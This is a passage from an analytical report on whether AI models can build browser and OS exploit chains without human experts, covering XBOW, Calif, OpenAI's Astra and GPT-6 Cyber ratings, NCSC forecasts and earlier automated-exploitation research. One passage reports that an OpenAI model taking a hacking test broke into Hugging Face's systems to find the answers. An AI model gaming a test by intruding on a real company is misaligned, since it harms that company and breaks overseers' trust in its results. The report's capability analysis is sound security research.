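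Three of the five vulnerabilities gave them control of the renderer, and the other two got them into the graphics process. The chain ended there, still inside a sandbox, so it was not a full chain. XBOW's chain got further with fewer vulnerabilities and in much less time, but XBOW had the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and experience from an earlier chain.

The models' reliability work was tedious, but the researchers could have done it by hand. Claude also supplied an idea they lacked. At one point they could read the graphics process's memory only in a converted form and didn't know how to recover the original data. Claude pointed them to a theorem about computer arithmetic that solved the problem. This makes it harder to separate machine labour from human judgement, because much of what people mean by insight is seeing that a result from another field solves the problem at hand.

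The researchers credit themselves with choosing what to show Gemini and giving Claude its four-word hint. From this experience, they list three advantages that people still have: knowing which information deserves attention, having insight that comes only from building exploits, and carrying out long chains of reasoning across many layers of a system.

Some of these advantages may last longer than others. The team attributes the first to the limit on how much text a model can consider at once, but AI companies can raise that limit or build tools that select what the model reads. The team's own experience gives some reason to doubt the second, because Quang Luong, who found all five flaws, was new to browser research. The third seems the most relevant to chains, because a decision about one link often depends on details of another part of the browser.

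Calif criticises both people who think AI can build such attacks effortlessly from start to finish and people who think AI is nowhere near human ability. It expects the strongest researchers to be those who know how to direct powerful models.

### Other developers who expect a lasting human role

When GPT-5 was a current model, Mohan Pedhapati and sudi made one of the clearest arguments that exploit chains still need expert judgement, in *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*. Their example was ForcedEntry, a chain that took over iPhones through a message sent on Apple's iMessage service. They thought AI agents could find many of its links, because each was simple on its own, but that an agent told only to hack iMessage would be "clueless about where to start". They concluded that AI systems could not replace the best humans, "at least for now". By July 2026, Pedhapati thought exploit development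 was largely solved.

They also pointed out that people take months to build such a chain, whereas GPT-5 worked for two hours on a single memory flaw in another program. Models were soon working for longer, and in Hacktron's July test Pedhapati had GPT-5.6 Sol work on one exploit for three days. The argument about where to start has held up better, because Pedhapati still set out the stages for the model himself.

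Sean Heelan changed his mind in the same direction. In May 2025, he told expert exploit developers in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that "the machines aren't about to replace you". He expected models such as OpenAI's o3 to make experts more efficient, particularly on problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Eight months later, he published his forecast about token throughput.

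In the spring of 2026, an exploit developer argued this more bluntly in the comments on Calif's blog. He used AI to look for variants of known flaws, maintain exploits and reverse-engineer programs, and agreed that it had raised the standard of that work. But he said that AI regularly producing full iPhone and Chrome chains without a researcher "feels more like snake oil", and told Calif to attack something with modern defences before drawing conclusions. A reply, apparently from Calif, warned him not to treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Calif's Chrome chain, published in July, partly supports both of them, because the models did a large share of the work against modern defences but researchers guided them throughout.

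In June 2026, Alisa Esage, a vulnerability researcher who teaches browser exploitation, described several weeks of full-time work on Chrome in which she found flaws in the renderer, the network service and the browser process (Esage, 2026). To write the exploits, she had to deal with three modern Chrome mitigations as well as the older ones. Her account doesn't show whether a model could have done this work alone.

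Her training business shows more directly what she expects people to contribute. Zero Day Engineering's advanced course, *Chrome Full Chain Exploit Engineering*, uses AI at every stage but also teaches her method of finding vulnerabilities, abstract models of the browser, and enough about how language models work to direct them well. Students must already understand browser internals. The course sells only if people believe such knowledge will remain useful, so her offering it is weak evidence that the knowledge will.

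The Chrome Security Team wrote in a post on 30 July that automated discovery of vulnerabilities now scales "far beyond the limits of human security expertise" (Google, 2026). People who expect a lasting human role can accept this, because it concerns finding flaws, not combining them into chains. More flaws may even make expert judgement more valuable, since there are more combinations to choose from.

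### Were the experts necessary, or only present?

XBOW and Calif showed that experts working with models can build these chains, and their accounts make it plausible that the experts helped a great deal. But neither repeated its project without experts, and a model working alone might also have succeeded, though more slowly or at greater cost.

Calif's four-word hint comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Claude failed the task without it and succeeded with it. This is good evidence that the hint made the difference for that model in that session. But a fresh attempt might have succeeded without the hint, and another agent told to question Claude's assumptions might have supplied the same idea.

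The human help that one model needs may also be unnecessary for the next. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how Claude, with human help, turned a public warning about a flaw in FreeBSD into a remote attack that gave full control of the machine. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its later model Mythos Preview exploited what appears to be the same flaw without help. However, FreeBSD was an easier target than a modern Linux system, partly because its kernel sat at predictable memory addresses.

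Calif also published the more than 40 prompts its researcher typed in that session. In some of the later ones, the researcher asks how to start the test machine or why the set-up needs a login server. The researcher was then learning from the model as well as directing it, so counting prompts would overstate the expertise the model received. Measuring expert help requires reading the prompts and judging which ones contained something the model had failed to work out.

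Models have needed very little direction on some easier targets. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. The firm asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to run code on a server using WordPress, the website software, without logging in. It told the model to use at most four agents and work for at least six hours. The model succeeded in just over ten hours, and the run cost about $25.

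Calif tried something similar with Ladybird, a new browser engine for which it knew of no published exploits. One of its researchers gave the AI the source code, and within a few hours the AI had an exploit that opened the calculator. Another researcher had found the same flaw a few days earlier, so it may not have been well hidden. These attacks weaken the claim that a model needs an expert to tell it where to start. But neither had to cross a series of sandboxes like Chrome's, so they are a poor test of whether a model can judge which links in a chain fit together.

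In another case, the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, had known about a flaw since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and that one of its researchers identified the exploitable vulnerability on 11 August. Calif is the founding partner of the OpenAI programme that publicised the result. By this account, the AI supplied something that experts had lacked for two years, but experts again directed it.

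Programs can also take over some of the judging. Calif says verification still needs people, but XBOW built its business on automating it. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* says XBOW's system reported 285 vulnerabilities and led the US ranking on HackerOne, where companies pay people who report flaws. Dolan-Gavitt, who is also a professor at New York University, attributed this to checking each finding with ordinary software, because language models' claims to have found a vulnerability are unreliable. These checks can't determine which of two unfinished exploits a team should abandon, and XBOW's researchers still made such decisions in August.

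A fair test would repeat XBOW's project on the same version of Chrome, with the same model, tools and $40,000 budget. In some runs, experts would direct the agents as they did in August. In others, the model would get one instruction from someone who doesn't build exploits, and no help after that. A run would count as a success only if the model found the flaws itself and its chain worked on a default installation. The testers would have to publish every prompt and failed run, including any runs stopped early.

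Such a test could disprove the need for experts far more easily than it could prove it. A single unaided success would show experts aren't strictly necessary. If ten unaided runs all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a method that succeeds that often fails ten times in a row about once in 20 tries. Those ten runs would cost $400,000. Anthropic's October 2026 chains may already include an unaided success, but the company hasn't published the records needed to check.

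### How far expert time fell

Exploit chains may need much less human judgement than before, even if every chain still needs some. Dolan-Gavitt's old figure of six to nine months for a team of four comes to 504 to 756 expert-days, at 21 working days a month. How much less time XBOW needed depends on how many people took part and on whether its earlier two-month chain counts as preparation. The table assumes full-time work throughout.

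| Researchers involved | Awarded chain alone | Average of XBOW's two chains |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 expert-days, a reduction of 84 to 126 times | 24 expert-days, a reduction of 21 to 32 times |
| Four | 24 expert-days, a reduction of 21 to 32 times | 96 expert-days, a reduction of 5 to 8 times |

The Hacker News describes a single researcher, which supports the top row for the awarded chain, but the number of people who worked on the earlier chain is unknown. Long days during the August campaign would reduce the gain, perhaps by half, and the older figure is only XBOW's estimate. Even on the least favourable figure in the table, the same specialists could build at least five times as many chains.

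Calif's project suggests a smaller saving. Three people working half-time for three months would put in 4.5 expert-months. Calif says top security firms used to spend six months to a year of full-time work on a similar chain, but gives no team size. If one person did that work, it would have taken 1.3 to 2.7 times as much expert time as Calif's project. A team of four would have taken 5 to 11 times as much.

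These savings weaken the practical side of the argument that chains need experts, but they don't refute it. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, a list of the company's work, has evidence for both sides. The entry for 5 August, about a WordPress chain, reads "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding." The entry for 10 August describes two remote attacks on macOS, completed in four hours, that gave full control of the machine without a login.

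The remaining hours may still be hard to supply if only a few people can make the important decisions. Luong's lack of browser experience suggests that this group has grown, but Esage's entry requirement suggests that it is still small. Teams may also start to run out of flaws unknown to the software maker before they run out of expert time. XBOW's chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws it used, and that could happen more often as software makers use the same models to search their own code.

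## What governments, institutes and AI developers have forecast

Public bodies and AI developers have also predicted how far AI will automate hacking. Their forecasts have dates and fixed wording, which makes them easier to check than most individual opinions. However, the main ones concern "attacks" or "exploits" rather than exploit chains. An exploit may need only one vulnerability, while an attack also involves picking a victim, delivering the exploit, avoiding detection and using the access. A forecast that attacks will still need skilled people can therefore turn out right even if AI systems build exploit chains unaided.

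### The UK's assessment to 2027

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in that period. It wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

The NCSC judged fully automated attacks "unlikely", which means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent on the standard British intelligence scale it uses. It also warned that technical surprise was likely. Its forecast runs "to 2027", which could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

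The NCSC uses "attack chain" to mean the steps of a whole intrusion, including changing malware and servers to avoid detection. It expected attackers to keep experimenting with automating some of these steps, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An AI system that built an exploit chain unaided would automate only that part of an intrusion, so it wouldn't refute the forecast.

The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It also thought it highly likely that AI would make attackers better at finding and exploiting zero-days if they were skilled enough to adapt models or build their own. For n-days, it noted that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and it was almost certain that AI would shorten it further.

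The NCSC's forecast of who would benefit has held up less well. It expected that in the near term only highly capable states, with enough money, training data and expertise, could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. Fifteen months later, XBOW built its Chrome chain with a commercial model and about $40,000 in model charges. XBOW wasn't running an operation against anyone, so the forecast may still be right as worded. But a small team of experts evidently didn't need a state's resources to build a very advanced exploit with AI.

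A breach in July 2026 tests the forecast about automation more directly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had been taking a hacking test, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains that they attacked the company to look for the answers instead of solving the test.

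This intrusion into a real organisation had no human attacker behind it. It refutes the NCSC's forecast if the attack was "advanced", but the NCSC didn't define that word. The intrusion is stronger evidence against the forecast than any laboratory exploit chain, but it is weak evidence about chain building, because breaking into a company's servers need not involve crossing a series of sandboxes.

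### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC published its annual review and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, reports two of the assessment's forecasts for 2028: states will be able to use AI in their cyber operations, and criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure.

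The first forecast, as techUK words it, could hardly turn out wrong, because the NCSC already believed in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI. The second is specific enough to check. But malware is software an attacker runs on a machine after getting in, so such an attack wouldn't show who or what had built the exploit.

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI as highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC saw attackers use AI in incidents it handled, but never in a way that made a new kind of attack possible.

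Incident records are a poor guide to how well AI can build exploit chains, though. Most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and deception, according to techUK's summary of the review. An attacker who can get in by these methods has no reason to use an exploit chain, so AI could become very good at building chains before the NCSC's figures showed it.

### Safety thresholds as implicit forecasts

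AI developers set safety thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stricter safeguards. These thresholds have no dates, but they show what a developer considers possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking a danger only if it can describe a plausible route from AI to severe harm that nobody could have achieved with the tools of 2021. Hacking is one of the three dangers it tracks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, but that systems "soon" would be.

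The framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. A model could therefore reach High without defeating a browser's full defences.

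The upper threshold, Critical, is about what a model can do alone, and either of two conditions is enough:

- A model with tools can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- A model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it "only a high level desired goal".

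The first condition is close to autonomous full-chain exploitation but does not require it. In a browser such as Chrome, the most severe result is control outside the sandboxes, which normally takes a chain, so a model that met the condition for browsers would have to build full chains unaided. But an attacker can compromise some critical systems with a single vulnerability, as Mythos Preview did with FreeBSD, and severity ratings usually describe one vulnerability at a time. On a generous reading, a model could therefore meet the condition without chaining exploits.

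A model could also build Chrome chains unaided and still not meet OpenAI's threshold, because Chrome is one system and the threshold requires "many". This breadth seems to matter, because OpenAI set the threshold out of fear that a model able to exploit all software would let a single actor cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems.

The second condition covers a whole attack, including delivery, so a model might meet it by using stolen passwords instead of an exploit. Neither condition covers reliability or cost.

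OpenAI made a more explicit forecast in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which Axios covered on 10 December in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company's scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

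That was a planning assumption rather than a probability, but it soon proved useful when OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI's December description of High also differed from its April wording. In December, High meant the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion is stricter than the April wording, and the second is looser because it requires assistance rather than automation. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which definition to use.

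### The decision that Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, while preparing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against giving this rating. It sells Astra, and the rating advertises the model's skill, but the rating also obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards, and it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do so.

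OpenAI's plain-language summary of the decision makes a weaker claim than the threshold requires. It says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That description would fit a "rescued" project on the scale of human involvement, but the threshold requires an "unaided" one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, describes the tests behind the decision, which were stricter than the summary suggests. Astra worked on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts could supervise it for safety and validate its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. Astra received a goal, source code, working copies of the target and ordinary research tools. It could also search the web and use up to 64 helper agents.

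In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and build an exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's mitigations, so they asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official stable release, which it did in another 12 hours. As OpenAI describes it, this was a full chain, because the attack began when the browser opened a web file and ended with commands running on the host computer.

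OpenAI claimed a nearly unaided full chain eight weeks before Anthropic made a similar claim in its October account of its Chrome attack, and OpenAI's claim is more precise about what people were not allowed to do. The experts' one useful contribution was to notice that the first result fell short and say what was missing. This was more quality control than exploit development, but without it the project would have ended with a chain that had never been tested against the browser's full defences.

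OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test disagree. According to the September announcement, Astra combined multiple vulnerabilities into a chain that took it from an ordinary user's rights to full control. According to the system card, published two days later, Astra found multiple vulnerabilities but used only one in the finished exploit, which it built within 12 hours. If the system card is right, the test shows that Astra could exploit a hardened system, but not that it could combine vulnerabilities.

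Outsiders can't resolve such questions, because OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and how the exploits worked. This protects users who haven't yet received fixes. The company also says it ran "several" of these long evaluations but describes the outcome of only two, so the failure rate is unknown.

OpenAI also reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test, but suspects that its training data covered some of the old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and also used two zero-days of its own.

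The strongest reason for caution comes from an outside test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions used zero-days in browsers and mobile phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

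These results are hard to reconcile with a full exploit chain against a stable browser release. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's tests also had no access to the public internet, whereas Astra could search the web in OpenAI's browser test and may have had more time or more helpers.

The evidence makes it plausible that Astra can build a browser chain with almost no human help. The evidence for the claim about "many" hardened systems is much weaker, since OpenAI describes two such targets and Irregular found no success on any. OpenAI had good reason not to wait for more proof, because a safety threshold is useful only if the company acts before the danger is certain. The rating is therefore a cautious judgement about risk and doesn't demonstrate that the first condition has been fully met.

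### A second model rated Critical

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and rated it Critical as well. The Insider reports that it solved 48.5 per cent of ExploitGym, a set of 869 known vulnerabilities, compared with 42.4 per cent for Astra. For each vulnerability, the model receives a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and must produce a working exploit within a token limit. Models that OpenAI rates Critical therefore fail more than half of these tasks, even though the tasks are easier in one respect than the Critical threshold requires, because the model does not have to find the flaw.

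According to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos încât l-a clasificat* (2026), an automated system built around GPT-6 Cyber identified 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, reproduced 1,724 and produced 948 working exploits. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* adds that 588 of the exploited flaws were previously unknown. All these figures come from OpenAI.

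Each exploit gives full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine. It could therefore be the last link in an exploit chain, and such links now appear cheap to produce in large numbers. An attacker starting from a web page would still need the earlier links, and many of the 948 flaws may be unreachable from inside a browser's sandbox.

### Whether the forecasts conflict

The table shows these forecasts as of December 2026. It includes one from January 2024, in which the NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks.

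| Date | Claim | Horizon | Subject | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | Two years | Attacks | Expired; AI's share of any increase is hard to isolate |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: systems will soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm | "Soon" | Hacking, among other dangers | OpenAI says Astra reached Critical for hacking in September 2026 |
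| May 2025 | NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely, and skilled people stay in the loop | To 2027 | Attacks | Nearly due; the Hugging Face breach counts against it |
| May 2025 | NCSC: AI will highly likely improve skilled attackers' use of zero-days | To 2027 | Exploits | Researchers have shown that it can; attackers' use is harder to observe |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: each new model could reach High | None | Exploits and attacks | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 |
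| August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra may have reached Critical | None | Exploits and attacks | OpenAI concluded on 1 September that it had |
| November 2026 | NCSC, as techUK reports it: a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure will probably use AI-powered malware | By 2028 | Attacks | Open |

None of these claims mentions exploit chains. The NCSC's forecast of May 2025 and OpenAI's decision about Astra appear to conflict most sharply, but whether they do depends on which condition Astra met. The first condition concerns only exploits. The second, a novel attack carried out from a single high-level goal, is almost exactly what the NCSC thought unlikely. OpenAI doesn't say which condition it relied on, but its plain-language summary paraphrases the first, and the browser and operating-system tests are evidence that Astra met it. If OpenAI relied on the first, both bodies could be right,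 because Astra could build exploits unaided while real attacks still needed skilled people.

Later ratings may not be comparable with Astra's. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, the company applied the existing thresholds to Astra. If a new version defines Critical differently, a future model could be rated differently from Astra even if it is equally able to build exploit chains.

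## How earlier forecasts of automated exploitation turned out

Researchers have announced several times since 2008 that they can build exploits automatically. Most of the early announcements were based on results against targets with the hard parts removed, while in 2026 some cautious statements became outdated within weeks. Both kinds of error affect how much to trust current forecasts.

### Exploits from patches, 2008

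In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues argued in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that people who have received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". Their system compared a program's old and new versions to find a safety check that the patch had added. It then wrote a formula describing every input that would reach the new check and fail it, and a solver searched for such an input. That input would probably trigger the flaw in the old version, which lacked the check.

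The system worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes. But the researchers counted any input that broke a stated safety rule as an exploit. Of the five inputs, one exposed protected files, one froze the machine, and three at first only crashed a program. The researchers then gained control by relaunching the attack until the program's memory happened to be arranged as they needed.

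Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that building an exploit from a patch takes five steps and that the paper's system automated only the second. Someone has to find what changed, work out which values trigger the flaw, get those values to the flawed code from outside, use the flaw to take control, and adapt the result to different systems. According to Errata, the second step rarely took a person more than a couple of minutes. The objection is slightly harsh, because in several cases the system started from a recording of the program handling a real web page or image, which covered part of the third step, but it is right about the fourth and fifth.

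The paper's forecast proved early rather than wrong. Errata's author thought that, for a major flaw, someone had probably already built a working exploit by hand within 24 hours of the patch. Eighteen years after the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol built a renderer exploit from V8's security fixes in a test by Hacktron.

### The AEG system, 2011

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, dropped the need for a patch. Their system found the vulnerability itself, using symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program with unknowns in place of real input and records the conditions leading down each path. It searched for an input ε that satisfied

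Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

The first condition holds if the input makes the program break a memory-safety rule, and the second holds if the input also transfers control to the attacker's code. When the solver found an input, the system ran the program on it to check that a command shell opened.

AEG, an automatic exploit generation system, produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes on average. Two of the flaws were zero-days. Ten exploits needed no hints, but a person had to supply part of the input for the other six, and nearly all of it in one case. Avgerinos and colleagues concluded that practical exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers", and that people were wrong to think untrained attackers would struggle to create zero-day exploits.

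They also said they had not tried to defeat common defences such as unpredictable memory addresses or memory that can't run as code. The system needed the program's source code, and only two of the 16 exploits worked over a network.

Dave Aitel, a veteran of the exploit business, read an early copy of the paper in December 2010 and wrote on the Dailydave mailing list that the system automated "some trivial exploitation problems" and that its authors then claimed it changed the world. One of the two zero-days was in Expect, a scripting language that already lets its user run commands, so the attacker gained little. Aitel misidentified the other. He called the introduction media trolling and admitted to doing the same himself, though he was "in sales". In *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review* (2010), Julien Vanegue, another security researcher on the list, considered the work high-quality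 formal research but pointed out that exploitation involves much more than generating an input that crashes a program.

The research did lead to a useful tool, Mayhem, from the same university, which later examined 37,391 programs for Debian Linux. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that it found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a shell, at $21 per exploit. David Brumley, who worked on all three systems, heads the company that sells Mayhem. By his figures, finding bugs was already cheap long before language models, but fewer than 2 per cent of the bugs became exploits.

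### Vanegue's list of unsolved problems

Vanegue set out what was missing in 2013. His abstract for *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge* observes that most research had used targets with defences switched off or very limited, and lists 11 central problems for anyone attacking the real thing. Vanegue (2018), in *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge*, returned to the list five years later and grouped the problems into five classes:

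- stating precisely what counts as a successful attack
- generating inputs that reach the flawed code
- coping with the enormous number of states a program can be in
- combining primitives, which he also called exploit chaining
- learning secrets about the target, such as where its memory lies

The third class explains why faster computers didn't settle the question. If a program makes 20 memory requests and each can be one of ten sizes, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a browser makes vastly more requests.

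Vanegue reported "little to no progress" on chaining in five years, although human attackers used it in most serious exploits. The difficulty he described is that an attacker who wants to get from a starting state X to a corrupted state Y must find intermediate states Z₁, Z₂ and so on, each reachable from the last. Each step may have several candidates, and nothing in the program shows which are useful. Exploit developers in 2026 mean something similar when they talk about judging which links fit together.

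In 2018 he concluded that nobody had solved automated exploit generation, and he warned his audience to "beware of folks telling you otherwise". For exploit chains, that conclusion held up for roughly eight years.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged the best-known test of the older methods, the *Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), to find out whether purpose-built computers could one day compete with the greatest experts in capture-the-flag contests. On 4 August 2016, seven machines played one another for about nine hours. They had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit those flaws and patch their own copies of the programs, and an air gap kept people from helping. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize.

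The organisers had simplified the target. *Rise of the Machines* (宋, 2016) describes how the programs ran on a modified Linux system with only seven system calls, where ordinary Linux has hundreds, and with no address randomisation or protection against running data as code. The scoring also rewarded good repairs and uninterrupted service, so a machine could do well without being an outstanding attacker. Vanegue thought the contest had only "scratched the surface".

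Mayhem then played against people in the annual contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Computerworld reported beforehand that observers did not expect it to do well. The human contest normally used a wide range of software, but LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) reports that the organisers adopted DARPA's format and simplified system that year, so the conditions were familiar to Mayhem. It finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners.

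In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Mayhem's builders blame its poor showing at DEF CON on technical problems and say that the programs there were fewer and much harder than DARPA's. Brumley adds that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. At one point, Carnegie Mellon's human team suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second by tracking the program's exact state.

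The machines were still far from handling real targets, such as the fully updated versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari that Loki, a member of the third-placed team, had broken at another contest earlier that year. Brumley said people were better at abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines at precision, brute force and scale. Calif's researchers drew up a similar list in 2026, but they put most of the work on a Chrome exploit chain on the machine's side.

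### The GPT-4 papers of 2024

Language models revived the strong claims, and two papers from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois attracted wide attention in 2024. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in websites, software packages and tools for managing servers. The agent exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when it had the public description of each flaw, but only one without it. The second tested a team of GPT-4 agents, with a planner directing specialists, on a similar set of web flaws that the agents knew nothing about. The team exploited 53 per cent of them when given five attempts at each.

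Neither experiment provides much evidence about exploit chains. An attacker who finds a flaw in a web application can often read its database or act as another user immediately, without having to discover a memory layout or escape a sandbox. The drop from 13 successes to one also shows that the first agent depended on someone else having found the flaw. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that working exploits for most of the flaws were already easy to find online and that the agent could search the web, so it might have retrieved answers instead of working them out. This was hard to check because the researchers had withheld their prompts.

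A year later, another test of the same generation of models gave the opposite impression. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) renamed the variables and functions in five well-known software security teaching exercises to keep models from recalling published solutions. None of the five models tested, including GPT-4o, wrote a working exploit for any of the altered exercises. Jin and colleagues concluded that current models posed "limited immediate risk".

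That result understated later progress for reasons visible in the study. Three of the models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The models improved their answers using another model's comments, apparently without seeing what happened when the code ran, feedback that Heelan considers essential. GPT-4o was usually only one or two mistakes from a solution. Jin and colleagues noted that they hadn't tested the reasoning models released during their research. Eight months later, Heelan published his QuickJS results.

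### Anthropic's statement of March 2026

The fastest reversal concerned exploit chains themselves. On 6 March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude "isn't yet writing 'full-chain' exploits". On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had built such exploits.

The March statement fairly described the evidence. In a companion post about its work with Mozilla, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Several hundred attempts to exploit them cost about $4,000 and produced only two working exploits, both in tests without a sandbox. Five other Claude models failed the same test completely.

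Anthropic did not treat the limit as lasting either. Ben Asher and colleagues called the two exploits an "important early warning sign" and said Claude was getting much closer to full chains. They stressed that their results were a lower bound on what Opus 4.6 could do, and expected models to improve as they got better at long tasks. The companion post said the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to "last very long". The words "isn't yet" were out of date a month later, so this forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious.

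A finding that a model can't do something applies only to that model, and its successor may already exist. Mythos Preview was almost certainly in development on 6 March, though neither post mentions it. The same caution applies to negative findings from late 2026, when, for example, Irregular did not see Astra break a fully hardened target.

These episodes can't show how often optimists or pessimists are right, because there are only a handful, people remember them for being striking, and Brumley had a part in three. They do suggest that when someone claims success, it is useful to check which defences the testers removed, and when someone claims failure, how old the model was and what tools it had.

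### Whether language models repeat the old claim

In one respect, the work of 2026 resembles that of 2011. Like Heelan's agents, AEG tested each exploit it proposed against an automatic check.

The two approaches search differently. A symbolic system must represent the program's possible paths exactly, and the work this takes can grow very quickly. In one of Brumley and colleagues' 2008 experiments, including one more function raised the number of paths from 496 to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory. They found that the solver usually solved a formula within minutes or not at all, so extra computing time helped little. The system also found only the kinds of flaw its programmers had described.

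A language model can skip most of the paths and guess at a promising one, as a person would. In the Firefox test, Claude began by naming the series of primitives it wanted, and it kept to that plan when it switched to a different flaw. When it couldn't see how to take the next step, it found another route. It was choosing its own intermediate states, the part of the problem on which Vanegue had seen almost no progress. However, those states all lay within one exploit, not between links of a chain.

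Heelan's forecast about tokens is significant because he had worked on the older approach himself. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, he recalls building a formula-based system in 2009. It could work on poorly protected devices, but he decided it was too limited to be a reasonable path to automatic exploitation in the real world. His 2026 agents got past modern defences, but only through known gaps, so his experiment doesn't show that models can invent new classes of attack, a kind of creativity Brumley reserved for people.

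The strongest evidence of a real change is that the old objections no longer apply to the best results. XBOW's chain worked against a hard target, a current version of Chrome with its defences on. Critics now object that experts directed the work. Mayhem and the other older machines worked without human help, but on easy targets. OpenAI and Anthropic say their newest models have exploited hard targets without human help.

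## How far models get along a chain in controlled tests

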